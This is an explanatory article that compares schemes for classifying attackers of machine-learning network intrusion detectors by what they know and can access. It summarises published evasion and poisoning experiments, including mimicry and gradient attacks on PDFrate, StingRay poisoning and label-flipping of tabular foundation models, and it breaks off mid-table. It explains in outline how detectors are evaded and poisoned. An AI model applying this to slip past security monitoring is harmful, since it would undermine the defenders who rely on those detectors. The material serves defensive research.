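# Classifying Attackers of Machine-Learning Intrusion Detectors by Knowledge and Access

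## How a machine-learning intrusion detector works and where an attacker meets it

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when it resembles an attack. A NIDS only needs to observe the traffic, whereas a host-based system has to run on every computer it protects. In a machine-learning NIDS (ML-NIDS), at least some of the alerts come from a model trained on past traffic.

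Such models make mistakes, and an attacker can try to cause them. Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2010, with very different assumptions about the attacker. In some, the attacker has a full copy of the detector, while in others the attacker knows almost nothing about it. How much a defender should worry about an attack depends heavily on these assumptions. Researchers therefore classify attackers by what they know and what they can access, and the classification follows the parts of the detector, from the packets on the network to the analyst who reads the alert.

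### Packets, flows and features

Computers send data in packets, small blocks that each carry a header with the source and destination addresses. Early NIDS inspected the contents of every packet. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why many later systems do not: encryption hides the contents, and inspecting each packet takes a lot of computing power. Many systems now analyze flows instead. A flow is a summary record of one communication between two endpoints, with entries such as its duration, packet count and byte count.

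Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, describe how a flow meter builds these records. The meter reads five values from each packet: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol (a port is a number that identifies a service or program on a machine). If it has an open record with the same five values, it adds the packet to that record's totals. Otherwise it opens a new one. The meter closes a record when the connection ends with an explicit signal, when no packet has arrived for a set time (typically 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks, 60 to 120 on quieter ones), or when the flow has run for a maximum period, typically 5 to 30 minutes. These settings affect the data, since a conversation with a 45-second pause produces one record under a 60-second limit and two under a 30-second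 limit.

Suppose malware on an office computer contacts a server the attacker runs. They exchange 10 packets totaling 5,000 bytes, with 2 seconds between the first packet and the last. The detector can calculate other measures from these three raw ones. Each measure the model receives as input is called a feature.

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | time of last packet minus time of first | 2 seconds |
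| Packets per second | 10 / 2 | 5 |
| Bytes per second | 5,000 / 2 | 2,500 |
| Mean gap between packets | 2 / 9 | 0.22 seconds |

The last row divides by nine because ten packets have nine gaps between them.

Detectors differ a good deal in how many such features they use, and Pekár and colleagues point out that there is no standard set. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a detector that keeps only duration, packet count and byte count, because many of the other available features were unrepresentative or empty. The detectors in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) use 30 features, including all four in the table. Some detectors use no hand-made features. The one in *A-THENA* (2026) takes the bytes of a flow's packets as input, and its model learns useful patterns from them.

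Two detectors can compute different values for a feature with the same name. One meter may measure duration from the packet that opens a connection to the packet that closes it, while a basic router measures from the first packet to the last. If the closing packet in the example came at 1.5 seconds and a stray packet followed at 2 seconds, the meter would calculate a rate of 6.7 packets per second and the router 5, with all ten packets counted in both cases. Sampling also distorts the values. A meter that kept only the first, fourth, seventh and tenth packets of the example would report a mean gap of 0.67 seconds instead of the true 0.22.

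Feature-extraction tools also change over time. *ConCap* (2025) reports that CICFlowMeter, a program that extracts flow features from recorded traffic, received over 30 updates that fixed, changed or added features in the roughly two years after October 2022. An attacker can therefore know that a detector uses "flow duration" without knowing what value it will compute.

### From a flow record to an alert

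*BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) divides a modern NIDS into four stages. Sensors capture the traffic, software extracts features, a selection step keeps the informative ones, and a trained model assigns each flow to a benign or attack class. Alerts then go to a security operations centre, where analysts triage them, deciding which to investigate.

The detector preprocesses the extracted features before classifying them. Byte counts can run into the millions while gaps between packets last microseconds, and many models handle such unequal ranges badly. A common remedy, min-max scaling, maps each value x to (x − min) / (max − min), where the minimum and maximum come from the training data. If durations in the training data ran from 0 to 100 seconds, the example's 2 seconds would become 0.02. If the training data also held one flow of 10,000 seconds, the same 2 seconds would become 0.0002. Categories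 must also be converted to numbers. A protocol field that can be TCP, UDP or ICMP becomes three numbers, with 1, 0, 0 standing for TCP. The pipeline in *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (2025) applies both steps to flow records that it generates from raw packet captures. Even an outsider who can measure the traffic perfectly cannot calculate the model's exact input without knowing the scaling.

The model is often a collection of decision trees, each a hierarchy of if/else conditions on the features. Pekár and colleagues consider such collections the best balance of accuracy and efficiency for most practical purposes, ahead of neural networks. Many models produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a flow counts as malicious. If the example flow scored 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 would produce an alert and a threshold of 0.8 would not. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also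 flags more innocent traffic.

That second effect limits the defender severely. Ahmad and Ahmed calculate that a detector with a false-positive rate of 1%, on a network with 10 million benign flows a day, generates about 100,000 false alerts daily. Suppose benign flows outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, a ratio that Pekár and colleagues describe as common in security data. The same network then carries 10,000 malicious flows a day, and even a detector that caught all of them would raise ten false alerts for every real one. An analyst would have to pick out the alert on the example flow from all the others.

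### Learning from labels, learning what is normal, and retraining

Older detectors rely on signatures, which are patterns that experts write to match known attacks. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that signatures raise few false alarms but miss attacks nobody has described yet. Anomaly-based detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms.

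Machine learning can serve either purpose. In supervised learning, developers train the model on flows with labels such as "benign" and "attack", and the model learns a boundary between them. An anomaly detector can learn from ordinary traffic alone, without attack labels. The example flow would trigger a supervised detector if it resembled the malicious flows in the training set, and an anomaly detector if it differed enough from what office computers normally send. According to Ahmad and Ahmed, anomaly detectors typically raise more false alarms than supervised ones when attack labels are available.

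Neither kind stays accurate indefinitely, because traffic changes as applications and protocols do. Researchers call this concept drift. Pekár and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy fell by 10% in a week. Their tutorial concerns traffic classification in general, so the figure may not carry over to intrusion detection. Still, it casts some doubt on the view of Ennaji and colleagues that an anomaly-based system needs no continuous updates once it has a model of typical behaviour, because an old model will flag new but harmless traffic if normal behaviour changes.

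The usual response to drift is to retrain the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes retraining either whenever a test detects drift or at regular intervals on recent data, which is simpler and puts less load on the system. Either way, traffic from the monitored network can end up in the training set, including traffic an attacker may have sent.

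### Evasion, poisoning and surrogate models

An attacker can interfere with this process through evasion or poisoning. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes malicious activity so that the detector classifies it as benign. The model itself stays the same. In the example exchange, the malware would evade the detector if the attacker's changes brought the score below the threshold. Poisoning interferes with training. The attacker adds samples to the training data or alters existing ones, for instance by changing their labels, so that the detector learns the wrong boundary.

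Apruzzese and colleagues restrict evasion to attacks in which the modified sample differs only slightly from the original and still does its malicious job. An attacker could also get past a detector by writing entirely new malware unlike anything in the training set, but that would be an ordinary failure to recognise a novel threat.

An attacker can train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the detector, look for inputs that fool it, and then try them on the real system. This approach relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. According to research summarised by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, transferability occurs because models trained for the same task often learn overlapping decision boundaries. Success also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is, so inputs that fool the surrogate are reasonable guesses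 but are not guaranteed to fool the detector.

The literature has long used three labels for how much an attacker knows about a system. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose before training). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to submit inputs and see the resulting predictions. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the learned parameters, or know the features and have data similar to the training set.

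The black-box label is the least clear of the three. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces available for normal use. This makes sense for an online service that returns a prediction to anyone who sends it a picture. A NIDS has no such interface, and elShehaby and Matrawy observe that normally only the people who manage the system would have access to its output. They therefore separate black-box attacks that need this output from those that don't, and regard only the latter as practical for an outsider.

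### The attacker's starting point

Most of this research assumes that the attacker has already broken in. In the scenario that Apruzzese and colleagues treat as typical, the attacker has a foothold, meaning control of one or more machines inside the monitored network, and wants to keep that access, and perhaps extend it, without being noticed. In the example of the infected office computer, the attacker can choose what the computer sends and when, and can see what comes back, but can't see the alerts.

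The attacker's foothold does not include the detector. An organisation typically runs its NIDS on a closely protected machine, to which the border router forwards traffic for inspection. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude attackers who can rewrite or switch off the detector, because such attackers have already defeated the whole defence and have more direct ways to reach any goal than disguising their traffic. Assuming a foothold also leaves out the first intrusion, and with it attackers who do not yet control an internal machine.

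What an attacker with a foothold can reach depends on where the detector came from. An organisation can build and maintain one in-house, possibly from open-source software. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes such a system, in which four models each receive ten features. Of those forty inputs, 28 are computed from the flow and 12 hold a fixed placeholder. An in-house detector's training data, feature list and model parameters are all stored on the organisation's own systems. The benign training data may be the company's regular traffic, and the malicious data may come from simulated attacks or outside security feeds. A determined intruder could in principle find the data, feature list and parameters, though the machines that hold them are usually well protected. If the detector is built from open-source code, anyone can also read at least the default design.

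With a commercial detector, the vendor trains the model on data that the customer probably never sees. The customer receives alerts and may add a few rules, such as a list of important servers, but otherwise knows little about how the model works. Because the vendor holds the training data, an intruder in the customer's network cannot steal it there, but a single breach of the vendor could help an attacker against every customer that uses the product. An attacker may also be able to buy the same product, which is rarely possible with a system that a company built for itself. But elShehaby and Matrawy caution that organisations configure their detectors so differently that a purchased copy may be a poor guide to the one in use.

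### Five places in the pipeline

An attacker can know or influence five things in the system that processes the office computer's ten packets, and Apruzzese and colleagues treat each as a separate axis of attacker capability. Four are the training data, the feature set, the trained model and the detector's output. The fifth is whether the attacker changes the packets themselves or the numbers that the detector has computed from them. The attacker controls the machine that sends the packets, but the numbers exist only inside the detector.

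| Place in the pipeline | What an attacker might know or influence | Who controls it, in-house | Who controls it, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read the examples, add to them or alter them | The organisation | The vendor |
| Feature set | Know which quantities the model receives | The organisation | The vendor |
| Trained model | Know the algorithm, its settings and its learned boundary | The organisation | The vendor |
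| Detector output | Learn how the detector classified a chosen input | The organisation's security staff | The customer's security staff, who receive alerts |
| Traffic or feature values | Change the packets, or change the numbers computed from them | Packets: whoever controls the sending machine. Numbers: the organisation | Packets: whoever controls the sending machine. Numbers: the vendor's software |

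## From white-box and black-box labels to separate axes of attacker capability

An attacker can be well placed at one of these five points and badly placed at the others. The labels white box, grey box and black box put all five on one scale, and researchers have given the same label to attackers who have little in common. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) compare two published evasion attacks that both assume a "black-box" attacker. One attacker knows every feature the model receives, while the other has only the raw data from which the features come. In the example of malware on the office computer, the first attacker would know that the detector calculates the mean gap between packets, while the second would know only which packets went out.

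Commercial products are just as hard to label. Suciu and colleagues describe a malware detector with a public architecture and private training data, collected from customers' machines. Some of its features are known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are secret, such as the program's reputation score. An attacker facing this detector is a grey-box attacker, but so is someone who has stolen the training data and doesn't know the architecture. Suciu and colleagues also point out that security companies often keep their features secret rather than their algorithms, whereas most earlier studies of transferability gave the attacker the features and varied the algorithm.

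### Influence, goals and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) offers an early alternative to the labels, classifying attacks by three properties. The first is the attacker's influence. A causative attack changes the training data, as in poisoning, while an exploratory attack targets the trained detector without altering its training, for instance by probing it. The second is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets malicious activity classified as normal, an availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information from the detector. The third is specificity, which ranges from attacks on a single example to attacks that aim to cause any error at all.

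Huang and colleagues present this as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H, and the attacker chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the detector sees later. The algorithm then produces a classifier f = H(D), where D is the training data after any corruption by the attacker. For each new example x, the defender compares the prediction f(x) with the true label y. An exploratory attacker can change only x, while a causative attacker can also change D and therefore f.

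The attacker's knowledge is a separate matter, which Huang and colleagues divide into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. They generally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They are more willing to treat the data as secret, because organisations often protect it separately. They also warn that it may be too pessimistic to plan for an attacker who knows everything and can therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly.

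One of their case studies varies how much the attacker knows about the traffic seen by a real type of network detector. The detector monitored traffic volumes on the links of Abilene, a backbone network. It used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main patterns in how volumes rise and fall together, and flagged traffic that did not fit them. The attacker sent extra traffic during training so that the detector would later miss a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. An uninformed attacker added traffic at random. A locally informed attacker could see the current volume on the link where the extra traffic entered. A globally informed attacker knew the volumes on every link, including future ones, which is impossible in practice but gives an upper limit.

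The locally informed attacker increased the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28% by raising average traffic on the links by only 10%. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who added a little traffic at first and more each week while the detector retrained. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% significantly raised the miss rate within a few weeks, while slower schedules took longer but were harder to notice. None of the later schemes described below has an axis for how long an attacker can keep this up.

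### Perfect and limited knowledge

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Their list of what an attacker might know is longer than that of Huang and colleagues:

- all or part of the training set;
- how the system turns real objects, such as packets, into features;
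- the type of learning algorithm;
- the trained model itself;
- the labels the classifier gives to samples the attacker chooses.

Under capability, Biggio and colleagues distinguish changes to the input data from changes to the feature vectors. Their lists already contain most of what later became the five axes. For their experiments, however, they reduced the lists to two scenarios, perfect knowledge and limited knowledge.

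With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. The model gives each sample x a score g(x) and classifies it as malicious unless the score is below zero. Starting from a malicious sample x₀, the attacker looks for the x with the lowest score, subject to a limit on how far it may differ from the original:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

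Here d measures the distance between the two samples and d_max is the largest change allowed. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker therefore collects similar data, trains a surrogate on it and minimises the surrogate's score instead of g(x).

Biggio and colleagues tested both scenarios on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 benign files. The detectors classified each file by its keyword counts, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. One target was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always get a malicious file past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often, even when the surrogate was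 trained on just 100 files, a fifth as many as the real training set.

The "limited" attacker in this experiment still knew how the detector computed its features and what type of model it used, and had data from the same source. The attacker also trained the surrogate on labels supplied by the target, but this mattered little. The targets had classified nearly every file correctly, so the true labels gave similar results. The attacker had the other advantages in both scenarios, so the experiment could not measure how much they helped, and its result does not show that ignorance barely hinders an attacker.

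Perfect knowledge did not guarantee success either. The same method often failed against neural networks because their scores were almost flat around many malicious samples and so did not show which way to change the sample. The attack worked much better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards known benign files. An attacker's results therefore depend on method as well as knowledge, which complicates comparisons where both change.

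### Eight scenarios and the PDFrate experiment

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) systematically separates an attacker's knowledge of a classifier into knowledge of its feature set (F), its training data (T), and its classification algorithm with the algorithm's parameters (C). Šrndić and Laskov rate each as high or low, which gives eight scenarios. Each scenario's name lists what the attacker knows well, so an FT attacker has high knowledge of the features and training data but not of the algorithm. The letter O denotes low knowledge of all three. Knowledge counts as high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage, even if it is incomplete, and the paper offers no stricter test.

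Šrndić and Laskov tried the scheme on PDFrate, an online service that scores how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. PDFrate was a working system outside their control, though not a network detector. It used 202 features and a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that vote. Public documents described 135 of the features, and Šrndić and Laskov found ways to change 68 of them. They could change 35 freely and could only increase the other 33. They tested only the four scenarios with high feature knowledge. They knew of no technique for an attacker who had to work out the features first.

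The experiment started with 100 malicious files, and PDFrate scored all but three of them at 100%. Šrndić and Laskov modified the files with two methods. The first, mimicry, copies the feature values of a benign file into the malicious one as far as possible. They tried 30 benign files for each malicious one and used their own classifier to pick the best result. The second, GD-KDE, applies the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues to a surrogate. It requires a model whose score changes smoothly, and a random forest's score does not, so they used it only in the scenarios where the attacker did not know the algorithm.

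With feature knowledge alone, the gradient method lowered the median score from almost 100% to about 33%. With the training data and the type of classifier added, mimicry lowered it to about 28%. The five-point gap compares two different methods, though, so it is a poor measure of what the extra knowledge was worth. Mimicry on its own gives a fairer comparison:

| What the attacker knew well | Median score after mimicry |
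|---|---|
| Features | 42% |
| Features and algorithm | 37% |
| Features, algorithm and training data | 28% |

Knowing the algorithm gained the attacker about 5 points, and having the training data added another 9. The gradient method also improved by 4 or 5 points when the attacker had the training data. The largest fall came before the attacker gained any of this extra knowledge.

Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributes most to an attack. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because every attacker they tested knew the features well, which leaves no attacker without that knowledge for comparison. Even the attacker with "features alone" had a substitute dataset of about 10,000 files, collected from web searches and a virus-scanning service. The experiment does show that an attacker can do serious damage knowing two thirds of the features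 and controlling one third. If the operator had set the threshold at 50%, at least three quarters of the modified files would have passed as benign in every attack except mimicry with features alone.

The training data also let the attacker predict the outcome before trying anything on the live system. When the attacker knew the algorithm but had only the substitute data, a local copy of the detector gave the modified files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. With the real training data, the local copy gave 29% and PDFrate 28%. This is useful against a NIDS, where a failed attempt may raise an alert and the attacker can't see the score.

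PDFrate was in some ways an easy target. Its developers had published much of its design, researchers could get its training data, and the model did not retrain during the tests. Attackers of network detectors usually have none of these advantages, so the low scores do not directly apply to those detectors.

### FAIL and the separation of knowledge from control

Šrndić and Laskov count the ability to change a feature as part of feature knowledge. Suciu and colleagues make it an axis of its own in their FAIL model, named after features, algorithms, instances and leverage. They also replace "high" and "low" with definitions that an experimenter can fill in exactly. If x is the list of all feature values for one sample, the four dimensions are:

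- **Features:** R, the subset of x that the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** A′, the learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's algorithm A.
- **Instances:** S′, the labelled training examples available to the attacker, which may overlap with the victim's training set completely, partly or not at all.
- **Leverage:** W, the subset of x that the attacker can change.

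In the PDFrate experiment, R contained 135 of the 202 features and W contained 68, so the attacker could change only about half of the known features. A single grade for feature knowledge would not have shown this limit.

The attacker prepares an attack with R, A′, S′ and W, and it must then work on a system that may differ in all four respects. Suciu and colleagues call this generalised transferability. Of the nine published attacks they checked against the four dimensions, six left leverage unspecified and four left feature knowledge unspecified. Readers of those papers have to guess whether the attacker had full control of every feature.

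They then weakened the attacker along one dimension at a time. One set of tests used an existing evasion attack on a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The others used their own poisoning attack, StingRay, which adds training examples that look normal but cause the model to misclassify one chosen target. They ran StingRay against a neural network that classified photographs and against Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps with 545,333 features. To simulate missing features in the image tests, for example, they cropped the attacker's copies of the images but not the victim's.

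The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the victim. For poisoning, it counts only attacks that had also succeeded on the attacker's own model, since an attacker would probably not launch the rest.

| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
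| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Some or all of the original training examples | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Control of some features | 4–80% | 70–78% | 32% |

Missing features hurt the attacker most in two of the three columns, and attackers who tested only on their own models would not have noticed. In the digit tests, attackers who lacked features succeeded on their own models 67% to 86% of the time and on the victim at most 7% of the time. For Android apps, the rates were 77% to 79% on the attacker's model and at most 12% on the victim. The PDFrate attacker with substitute data also overestimated their success, but by less. Suciu and colleagues suggest that secret features may be a promising defence.

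Attackers with more leverage succeeded more often, up to a point. With digit images, attackers who could change 18% of an image succeeded 4% of the time, those who could change 41% succeeded 34% of the time, and those who could change 62% did as well as attackers who could change everything. The Android attacker who could change only features from an app's manifest, a file listing its permissions and components, succeeded in 32% of attempts even with the full training set.

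The success rates in the photograph column vary little. Suciu and colleagues cite some of them as evidence that more knowledge does not always bring more success, and their explanation is plausible in places. For example, an attacker with a larger set of training examples may build the attack on examples the victim never had. But they used only 100 targets, and a success rate of 70% measured on 100 attempts has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance.

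The digit results also seem to contradict those from PDFrate. In each experiment, one attacker lacked about a third of the features. PDFrate's scores still fell steeply, but the digit attack almost stopped working. This may be partly because the digit attacker had to produce one particular wrong answer, whereas the PDFrate attacker only had to make a file look less malicious. The two experiments also measured success differently. Together they show that feature knowledge should be its own axis, but they don't show how much a missing feature would hinder an attacker facing a NIDS, because none of the targets in these tests was a network detector.

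### The five axes and their levels

Apruzzese and colleagues combined and extended the taxonomies of Huang and colleagues and of Šrndić and Laskov to build their scheme for NIDS. They call an attacker's knowledge of or control over one element of the detection system a "power". The scheme has five elements, each with its own levels.

| Axis | Levels | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, read, write | Access to the examples from which the detector learns |
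| Feature set | None, partial, full | Knowledge of the quantities the model receives |
| Detection model | None, partial, full | Knowledge of the trained model's configuration and learned boundary |
| Oracle feedback | Absent, limited, unlimited | Information about the detector's output for inputs the attacker chose |
| Manipulation depth | Problem space, feature space | The ability to change traffic, or to change the numbers computed from it |

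On the training-data axis, read and write access are separate abilities, and an attacker can have either or both. Read access may let the attacker train a similar detector, and write access lets the attacker poison the real one.

The feature-set axis covers only what the attacker knows. An attacker who adds examples to the training data changes the values the model learns from, but does not find out which features it uses by doing so. An attacker who knows every feature may still know little about the model. For example, the attacker on the office computer might learn that the detector uses all four features in the earlier example, but not how it weighs a short duration against a high packet rate.

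Oracle feedback requires a way to send inputs and a way to learn the result. Malware that sent a thousand test connections unnoticed would still get no feedback if it could not find out which ones raised an alert. "Oracle" has other meanings in this literature. Suciu and colleagues, for example, use it for whoever assigns the true labels to training examples, such as a virus-scanning service.

Two attacks can aim for the same feature change but differ in manipulation depth. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to record a duration of 4 seconds for the example flow instead of 2. In the problem space, the malware has to spread its ten packets over 4 seconds, which lowers the packet rate from 5 per second to 2.5. In the feature space, a researcher can replace the 2 with a 4 and leave the packet rate at 5, although no ten-packet flow could produce that record.

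An attacker profile consists of one level on each axis. The training-data axis has four possible settings because an attacker can have both read and write access, so the scheme distinguishes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 profiles, compared with three under the old labels. Many of the 216 are unlikely or redundant, because power on one axis often brings power on another. The two "black-box" attackers that Suciu and colleagues began with now have different profiles, because one has full knowledge of the features and the other has none. The "white box" label is also ambiguous, since an attacker who knows the whole model may be able to change real traffic or only numbers in a file.

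### How the schemes compare

The NIST definitions of the three labels come from its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with the 2011 paper. This taxonomy is about machine learning in general rather than NIDS. According to the OECD's catalogue entry on it, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the taxonomy covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stages of a system's life at which attacks occur.

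| Attacker's power | FTC | FAIL | White, grey and black box | Five axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading training data | T, high or low | I, the examples available | Full in a white box; similar data possible in a grey box | Read |
| Writing training data | Not covered, as the scheme is for evasion | A limit on the number of poisoned examples, outside the four dimensions | Outside the labels | Write |
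| Knowing the features | F, high or low | F, the readable features | Possible in a grey box | None, partial, full |
| Knowing the model | C, high or low | A, the algorithm the attacker uses | Full in a white box; architecture alone possible in a grey box | None, partial, full |
| Receiving feedback | No separate component | A limit on queries, outside the four dimensions | Possible in a black box | Absent, limited, unlimited |
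| Changing particular features | Part of F | L, the writable features | Outside the labels | No axis |
| Changing real objects or only numbers | No separate component | No separate dimension | Outside the labels | Problem or feature space |

FAIL is the most precise of these schemes for designing an experiment, because a researcher can set R to 60% of the features and measure the result. In the scheme of Apruzzese and colleagues, by contrast, "partial" covers both an attacker who knows one feature and an attacker who knows all but one. The results for digits and Android apps suggest that such differences can decide whether an attack works. The five axes don't include leverage, but they are better suited to describing a threat to a NIDS, where feedback is hard to get and an attacker normally has to work through real traffic. Neither FTC nor FAIL has an axis for either constraint.

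All of these axes describe an attacker's means. FTC, FAIL and the five axes omit the goals that Huang and colleagues set out, yet those goals affect how much power an attacker needs. In their study of a spam filter, an attacker who wanted to make the filter useless needed to know little more than the victim's language, but one who wanted it to block a particular email had to guess many of the words in that email. Likewise, two NIDS attackers with identical profiles may pose quite different threats if one wants to hide a single connection and the other wants to overwhelm analysts with false alerts.

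## Access to the training data

Apruzzese and colleagues grade an attacker's access to the training data as none, read or write, but two common situations fit these levels badly. An attacker may have data similar to the detector's training data without ever seeing the training data itself. An attacker who can't open the dataset may also send traffic that the organisation later adds to it. The attacker whose malware is on the office computer could be in both situations, because the malware can record the computer's traffic and send more.

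| Kind of access | What the attacker in the office might have | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the actual data | A copy of the flows the detector learned from, with their labels | Training a close copy of the detector; checking whether particular flows are in the set |
| Holding similar data | Flows recorded on the infected computer, or a public dataset | Training a surrogate that may or may not resemble the detector |
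| Writing directly | Permission to add or change records in the stored dataset | Poisoning with chosen feature values, and possibly chosen labels |
| Influencing indirectly | The ability to send traffic that the organisation may use for retraining | Poisoning, if the traffic gets in, with labels that someone else assigns |

An attacker can have one kind of access without the others. For instance, someone who broke into an outside security feed might be able to add records to the training data but not read the rest. The survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, which covers work up to March 2021, lists four poisoning attacks. Three assume an attacker who can both read and write the training data, and one, from 2010, assumes an attacker who can only write to it.

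### Reading the data or holding something similar

An attacker with the actual training data could train a similar detector and learn the minimum and maximum of each feature, which would reveal the scaling. But the data are hard to reach. Apruzzese and colleagues expect an in-house dataset to be on a machine with strict access rules, or in a separate network segment that infected office computers can't contact. If similar data worked almost as well, an attacker would have little reason to seek the actual data.

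Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* for detectors on the CAN bus, the internal network that connects a car's electronic control units. The bus has no encryption or authentication and delivers every message to every unit, so an attacker who controls one unit can record all the traffic and send forged messages. The six detectors in the study modelled normal messages and flagged messages that they reconstructed or predicted badly.

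Longari and colleagues studied three attackers who tried to disguise malicious messages. The first knew the model and its training data, the second had only the training data and used it to train a surrogate model, and the third had neither and trained a surrogate on separate data. To simulate the third, they split each of two datasets into two non-overlapping parts, one for the detector and one for the attacker. One dataset came from more than two hours of driving, with simulated attacks added, and the other contained real attacks on a running car.

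The table shows the average percentage-point drop in recall (the share of malicious messages that a detector catches). All three methods adjust a message step by step to lower its anomaly score.

| Attack method | Model and training data | Training data only | Similar data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay BIM | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| L2 BIM | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Having the real training data instead of similar data made almost no difference to the damage an attacker could do. Also knowing the model roughly tripled the damage with the best method. Longari and colleagues conclude that having only the training data is closer to having no information than to knowing the model.

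Two details of the calculation make the real data look slightly less useful than they were. First, the averages for the outsider include cases where the surrogate and the detector had the same architecture, while the averages for the attacker with the training data exclude them. With a small recurrent network as the surrogate, the average fall was 8.3 points for the outsider and 8.0 for the attacker with the real data, but the outsider's figure drops to 7.5 without the same-architecture cases. Second, the results for one type of attack look odd, because four detectors caught 12 to 17 points more malicious messages after changes so small that their average size rounds to zero. This is more likely due to an inconsistent baseline than to the changes, and it lowers the averages for the attacker with the real data. Correcting for both would probably give that attacker an advantage of only a few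 points.

A bigger limitation is that the outsider's data came from the same car as the detector's, so an attacker with "no access" in this study still had data very similar to the training data. An attacker who drove a car of the same make and model might collect data almost as similar. But office networks differ from each other much more than two such cars do, and malware on one computer may record only that computer's traffic.

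Having the original training data helped attackers more in earlier experiments, where the substitute data was less similar to it. Attackers of both PDFrate and the Android malware detector did clearly better when they had all the original data. The value of reading the training data seems to depend on how good a substitute the attacker can find, and the outsider in the car experiment had an unusually good one.

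### Writing to the data

Apruzzese and colleagues discuss as a case study a poisoning attack, designed by Li and colleagues (2018), that needs direct write access to the training data. The attacker could read the whole training set and add samples to it, but could not change the features or labels of existing samples. The attacker knew the features but not the model's internal settings, and got no feedback from the model. In tests on the KDD99 and Kyoto 2006 datasets, the added samples shifted the model's decision boundary enough to cut accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%.

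A detector that is right 50% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious records does no better than random guessing, and its operator would probably notice soon. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would do better with a model that works normally except on the attacker's own traffic.

Apruzzese and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic for three reasons. Getting both read and write access to the training data is very hard, even for experts. Full knowledge of the features is unlikely, because a detector may calculate some features just before training and drop others that are stored in the dataset. Both datasets are also too old to represent modern networks or recent attacks.

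The difficulty of getting access is the most convincing of these reasons. The age of the data limits how far the accuracy figures apply to current detectors, but it doesn't affect whether an attacker could write to a training set. An attack that works with full knowledge of the features might still work with somewhat less. The attacker in this study had read access, write access and full feature knowledge together, so the result can't show how much the attack depended on each.

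### Who chooses the labels

An attacker who can get a record into the training data cannot necessarily choose its label. An attacker who can edit the dataset may be able to do both. One who only sends traffic can influence a flow's features, but its label comes from the organisation's analysts, an outside feed or the existing detector. Longari and colleagues point out that poisoned data often have to get past human experts or an earlier version of the same detector before being used in training with the wrong label.

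Some anomaly detectors learn from ordinary traffic and treat everything in their training set as normal. An attacker who gets traffic into that set doesn't need any control over labels.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers with different amounts of control over labelled network flows. It tests TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two models already trained on large amounts of other data. A user gives such a model labelled rows, called the context, and new rows to classify, and the model's parameters stay the same. In each trial, the context held 2,000 flows, half of them benign, and the model classified 1,000 others. The table gives the averages of five trials on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network flows.

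| What the attacker could do | Share of context affected | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel malicious flows as benign | 20% | Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
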